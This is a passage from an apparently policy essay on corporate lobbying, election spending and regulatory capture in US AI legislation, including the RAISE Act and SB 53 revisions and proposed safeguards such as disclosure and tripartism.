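Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any of the frontier safety laws existed. The counts also measure how often experts named a channel, which may differ from how well it works.

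A newer study reports larger numbers, but they are harder to interpret. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. Their list of 27 mechanisms includes hyping a technology and disregarding existing law, neither of which necessarily changes any regulation. A quarter of the articles came from a collection about capture that the researchers had compiled themselves. The two people coding each article chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. The study is more useful as a checklist of tactics than as a measure of how much capture there is, which the researchers say they did not try to estimate.

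### What lobbying costs

Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Spending has kept rising. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying from July to September, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The companies use different accounting methods, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculates that the three companies' combined spending rose 61% in a year. Meta still spends far more than any of them. Fortune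 (2026) reports that it spent $7.1 million in the first three months of 2026.

These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying spending equaled about 16 minutes of its revenue. Spending $2.11 million to oppose a hypothetical rule that would cost a developer $100 million would pay off if it lowered the rule's chance of passing by just over two percentage points.

US law requires companies to disclose the subjects they lobbied on, but not the positions they took. OpenAI's filing lists cybersecurity tests for advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors who share information. A reader can't tell from it whether OpenAI asked for tougher or easier tests.

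### Election spending in 2026

Both groups worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
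|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Best-known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's main fundraising arm had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI is not among Leading the Future's main donors, and both Anthropic and OpenAI stress that they are independent of the groups. But Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future, and that Public First has taken millions from donors it doesn't name. Meta planned to put $65 million into super PACs for state elections,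 according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The two groups' fiercest fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan involving Alex Bores, who helped write New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, but nobody knows how he would have done without either group's spending.

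The victory also hurt Leading the Future by mobilising supporters of AI safety, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a second planned donation of $25 million. In South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, the group spent $4.1 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate who lost. In Florida it spent over $2 million on the winning candidate for governor, Byron Donalds, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

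A donor can still benefit when candidates it supported hold office. Public First backed Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who helped release the outline of the SAFE AI Act 16 days after the election, and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, who is now entering Congress. SAFE goes considerably further than the bill Anthropic has been showing to lawmakers, so Anthropic's donations have not secured the bill it wanted. They may make lawmakers more receptive to its lobbyists when Congress settles the details.

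Leading the Future has the easier task, since blocking a bill takes fewer allies than passing one. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The group would therefore need only 41 senators who preferred to do nothing, and it could win them over without changing voters' minds about AI. Its strategy was to advertise on subjects such as jobs and immigration, often without mentioning AI.

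### Codes, research and jobs

Companies also help write the rules. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, but model providers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the process. Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts weakened the Code until its human rights protections were optional. The companies evidently did not control the outcome, though, since the final safety chapter was still demanding by American standards and Meta refused to sign.

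Companies also influence policy through research, though more slowly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that an article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had not disclosed the commercial affiliations of five of its 17 authors, one of whom was Meta's vice president of AI research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) cites a former Google policy employee who described deliberately using a professor to influence policy. Companies can fund academics who already agree with them, so they don't have to change anyone's opinion. Academics who study large models also often need a company's computing power.

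People also move between the companies and the bodies that study or regulate them. Two contributors to the SB 53 study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues later joined developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also co-led the 2025 state report behind the law, is now at Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen instead moved from Oxford to the state office that receives incident reports and badly needs technical staff.

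These moves don't show that the study was biased, and some of its recommendations would increase scrutiny of developers. The subtler risk is that a researcher or official who hopes for a job at a developer will treat it leniently beforehand, and readers can't detect that from an author list. In a clearer example from France, Wei and colleagues recount how Cédric O, a former minister known as a critic of the technology industry, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the EU's AI Act.

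Governments can also use a person's past employer as a reason to exclude them. The White House removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI after four days, although he had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Under a conflict-of-interest rule, a new official would normally have to sell the shares, as Burns did, and stay out of decisions about the former employer. CAISI lost a director who understood frontier models, and other researchers learned that selling their shares might not be enough.

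### How the RAISE Act changed

New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025. Of the 79 letters legislators received about it, 73 supported it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign it, and state procedure let her negotiate changes in private.

The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages saying the act would destroy jobs. State senator Andrew Gounardes, the act's other author, said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists. Both sides also helped fund Hochul's re-election campaign. Bores co-hosted a dinner that raised nearly $250,000 for her. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from the president of Tech:NYC, a trade group that had lobbied against the bill,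 and from Ron Conway, a donor to Leading the Future.

In December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the state's AI bill with language almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State New York (2025) reports that legislative leaders got some of what she had cut restored, and that she signed the bill on condition that they amend it in the new year.

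| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the developer finds an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | The same limit, added on 5 September 2025 |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft |

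The ban on release was weaker than it sounds. According to MultiState, a policy tracking firm, it applied to a model that the developer itself had judged too risky. A careless company could have avoided it by judging its model safe. But the ban would have given prosecutors a case against a company whose executives released a model even though its staff had documented a serious danger.

The change to the theft rule is harder to justify. A report is most useful before anyone has misused the stolen weights. Gounardes's office said he had written the original wording to close California's loophole. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had also required reports of thefts that created a safety risk. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had requested the change to the bill, Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer". His spokesman said the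 amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The legislature refused to release its correspondence.

Some of the requests companies made to California are public. OpenAI wanted the state to treat compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with state rules. SB 53 partly does this by letting developers follow federal incident-reporting rules if the state accepts them as strict enough. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected to a provision in an earlier bill that would have let officials see unredacted safety plans, and SB 53 doesn't give the state that power. SB 53 also lost its requirement for outside audits, which experts advising Newsom had recommended, but no public record shows who asked for the deletion.

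The theft rule comes closest to capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. The public lost an early warning, companies benefited, and the industry was lobbying hard against strict rules in both states. But evidence that the lobbying caused the change is missing. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that Hochul's rewrite went beyond what Tech:NYC had asked for, and that the group preferred some of the original wording. She may have wanted to match California for its own sake, or to avoid a fight with President Trump, who was about to order a legal campaign against state AI laws. After she signed, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy", which is also a respectable public reason for the change.

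The industry's gains were not permanent everywhere. Less than a year after California deleted its audit requirement, Illinois passed one with almost no opposition.

### Whether developers want to shut out rivals

Most of this lobbying aimed to weaken rules. Critics of Anthropic accuse it instead of seeking strict rules to protect its position, the kind of capture Stigler described. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

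Sacks renewed his criticism in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" and could slow down without anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his warning that if they made regulation a condition of slowing down, it would look like blackmail. He also objected to sending outside evaluators to police competitors that had not reached the frontier.

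Sacks is right that either company could pause alone. But a company that does so may lose its customers to the other, and an agreement between them to pause could break antitrust law. A company would ask for a rule that binds both whether it sincerely wanted to slow down or wanted to burden its competitors, so the details of the rule are better evidence of its motives than the request.

The revenue thresholds count against Sacks's charge. When SB 53 passed with Anthropic's support, the San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies that met the law's thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta can easily afford a compliance department. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to Sacks that simple rules with thresholds would protect start-ups.

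Even when a law exempts companies below a revenue threshold, compliance can take a larger share of revenue from a company just above it than from a much larger one. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million. That is 1% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, and about 0.006% for Anthropic. Still, the audit is a minor expense compared with training, on which a new developer may have to spend a billion dollars or more before it can compete at the frontier. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the worry about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when training runs cost that much.

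Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is more ambiguous. Suppose the leading developer builds a much stronger model on 1 January and its closest rival builds an equally good one on 1 April. If both must wait 90 days before using their models for research, the leader keeps its three-month advantage. If only the first company to reach a new level has to wait, the rival catches up. The second rule would hurt Anthropic, but the first could protect its lead, so Congress should check carefully which one a bill contains.

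Anthropic's behaviour on earlier bills also fits poorly with a plan to keep rivals out. It asked for changes to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*. The amended bill had weaker penalties, and a company that wanted to burden its competitors with regulation would hardly have asked for a milder law. Anthropic may instead support moderate rules close to what it already does. That carries its own risk, because a law that makes the leading company's current practice the standard requires that company to change almost nothing.

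OpenAI and Anthropic now both favour a uniform federal standard, though OpenAI wants states to stay out and Anthropic has supported state laws while Congress fails to act. A shared request from the two leading companies deserves more suspicion than a request from one of them. Both already have staff who know the government's testers, and both commented on a secret review framework that smaller companies couldn't read. A uniform review would be much less useful for excluding rivals if the government published the criteria, set a deadline for each decision and charged small developers nothing.

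People who accuse others of regulatory capture can also have something to gain. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some such accusations, citing statements by Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies that would prefer lighter rules. Sacks is also a venture capitalist. Opposition to regulation also comes from outside industry. In early 2026 the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill modelled largely on SB 53, with the same $500 million threshold. AI companies didn't seem particularly worried by the bill, according to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*.

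### Why companies should have a say

Developers have a constitutional right to petition the government, and legislators would write worse laws if developers never used it. For example, an engineer from a developer could quickly explain why a reporting rule that counted every failed login as an attempted theft would overwhelm a small state office with reports. Companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic's support for SB 53 helped legislators answer the claim that no developer could accept the bill.

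*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Dean Ball wrote before he joined OpenAI, argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Ball expects a central AI regulator to face at least as much pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals whose work AI threatens as from technology companies. A medical association that persuaded officials to ban AI from giving health advice, for example, might protect its members' incomes but harm patients. This is a good reason to guard against every organised interest, but AI companies have unusual advantages because they know more about the product and can spend more.

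### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to publish who asked for what. California could publish the name of whoever requested each late amendment and the reason they gave, which would have quickly settled the question about stolen weights. The European Commission already discloses its senior officials' meetings, and campaigners used those records to calculate that 77% of the meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that disclosure would be enough. A legislator with no other source of technical advice will still consult the companies, even if every conversation is made public.

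Governments therefore need their own experts. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $18.5 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, almost twice CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. The money Leading the Future and Public First spent on the midterms would have funded CAISI for more than 11 years. Wei and colleagues also recommend public computing power and independent research grants, so that academics can study large models without a company's permission.

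Cooling-off periods limit what officials may do after they leave government. Under U.S. federal law, former senators may not lobby Congress for two years, and former House members and senior staff face one-year limits. They can still take a job at a company immediately and advise the colleagues who do the lobbying. A total ban on working for developers would close that gap, but few people who understand frontier models would take a government job on those terms. A narrower rule could bar former officials, for two years, from working on any model they had tested or any rule they had written, and better government pay would also help.

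In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious safeguard, which they called tripartism. They would give a public-interest group the legal right to see all the information the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with a company, and sue or prosecute on the same terms as the regulator. A company that won over the officials would still have to deal with the group.

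In the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could rely only on published documents and could not sue under SB 53. Under tripartism, a group like it could have read OpenAI's confidential risk summaries, questioned the company with officials present, and gone to court if the officials did nothing.

Developers would reasonably worry about their secrets, so the group's staff would need the same confidentiality duties as public officials, with penalties for leaks. A company could also try to win over the group. Sacks already claims that METR, the evaluator working inside Anthropic, is too close to the company's investors and staff. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the position contestable, so that a rival group can replace one that has become too friendly. California could appoint a group for three years and then invite others to apply. The state would probably have to pay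 for the group's engineers, because a group that relied on donations from AI companies or their shareholders would have much the same conflict of interest as an auditor the companies hire.
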